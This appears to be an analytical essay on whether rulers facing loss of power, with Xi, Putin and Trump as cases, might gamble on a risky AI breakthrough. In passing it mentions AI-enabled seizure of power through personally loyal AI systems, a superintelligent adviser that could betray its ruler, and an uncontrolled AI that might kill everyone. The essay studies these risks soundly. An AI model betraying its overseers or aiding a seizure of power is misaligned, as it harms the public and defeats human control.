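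The ruler of a leading AI power could become insecure quickly. Kaiser Wilhelm II seemed safe in 1914 and fled into exile four years later. If China invaded Taiwan and failed, its leader might face angry generals while still controlling one of the world's two strongest AI industries. That leader would have both a motive to gamble on an AI breakthrough and the means to try, although a war over Taiwan would probably also cut off much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

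*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk (2026)* notes that arms races have been most dangerous between existing rivals, where they are associated with a markedly higher chance of war. The United States and China fit this description. But the paper leaves open whether faster AI development makes war between great powers more likely, since AI may help defenders more than attackers.

### China, Russia and the United States in 2025 and 2026

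There is no good public evidence that any of these countries' leaders has taken risks with AI to avoid punishment after losing office. Their situations also differ greatly.

Xi Jinping has the means to make such a bet, and he might have reason to fear losing power. In 1989 the Communist Party removed its general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, who was not the country's real leader, and kept him under house arrest until he died in 2005. Xi has also made enemies by purging officials and officers. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, one of the two vice-chairmen of the commission that runs the armed forces. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of the other, Zhang Youxia. These purges could mean that Xi feared a plot, or that he was secure enough to remove anyone he liked.

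China's AI policy doesn't look like a desperate bet. The "AI Plus" plan the government published in August 2025 was mostly about getting factories, hospitals and public offices to use AI. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans get to AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. That strategy would be much less attractive to a ruler who expected to fall within two years, so China's policy is some evidence that Xi doesn't expect to.

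Vladimir Putin has more reason to worry, because he is responsible for a costly war and faces an ICC arrest warrant. In 2017 he told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. But Russia has little of the computing power needed to compete, and sanctions make it hard to buy more. Russian and Ukrainian forces have both used AI in drones, which is an ordinary response to a war where both sides rely on them. Putin's larger gambles in Ukraine have been with soldiers and territory.

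Talk of an AI race is common in the United States. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration's promise to remove regulatory barriers. Trump might also have personal reasons to fear leaving office, since prosecutors had brought four criminal cases against him before he returned to the presidency. But in 2024 the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity for official acts, which would partly protect him after he leaves, and an AI breakthrough wouldn't entitle him to a third term.

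The timing also suggests other motives. In 2024, before Trump returned to office, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended developing AGI through a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Rivalry with China and pressure from AI companies are enough to explain why American politicians want to move fast. Private companies run the leading American AI projects, so a president who wanted a crash programme would have to persuade or compel them. Relaxing the rules would be easier, but that might benefit the companies as much as the president.

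RAND has also published alternatives to a race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to focus on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter enemies' AI weapons. Unlike a president who will retire safely, a ruler who may not survive the year gets little benefit from keeping the country's long-term options open.

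### Why a ruler might refuse

An autocrat may fear a superintelligent AI more than he fears his enemies. Egorov and Sonin argue that dictators choose mediocre advisers because competent ones know when to betray them, and a superintelligent AI would be an extreme case of a competent adviser. The people who control the AI might be just as dangerous. Fearon cites research by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on how the head of an AI project, a general or a head of state could seize power using AI systems that are loyal to one person. A ruler who funds a successful programme may therefore give its director the means to overthrow him. If success protected the ruler only three-quarters of the time, the programme in the worked example would give him a 30% chance of staying in office instead of 40%, and he would gain nothing from it.

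Rulers may also care about what happens after they are gone. The example treats a catastrophe as no worse than prison or death, but a ruler who has children, or who hopes the country will remember him kindly, may think it much worse. With no safe exit, he would turn down the programme if a catastrophe were worth less than −7 to him, a little more than twice as bad as punishment. An uncontrolled AI that might kill everyone could easily be that bad, though a failed weapons system or a wrecked economy might not be. Concern for heirs is therefore more likely to prevent the most extreme bets than the moderately reckless ones.

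A ruler in immediate danger usually has quicker options than an AI breakthrough. He can arrest the plotters, pay the army more, declare martial law or flee the country. South Korea has an advanced technology industry, but when President Yoon Suk Yeol wanted to break a political deadlock, he sent soldiers to parliament. AI would be most useful to such a ruler for speeding up an older method, such as finding and arresting protesters. Using a faulty system for this would be cruel to the people it wrongly identified, but it would be a much smaller gamble than rushing to build a superintelligence.

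The rulers best able to attempt an AI breakthrough are mostly secure in office, at least for now. They may still take serious risks with AI because they fear a rival or underestimate the danger, and promising them a comfortable retirement would not address either problem.
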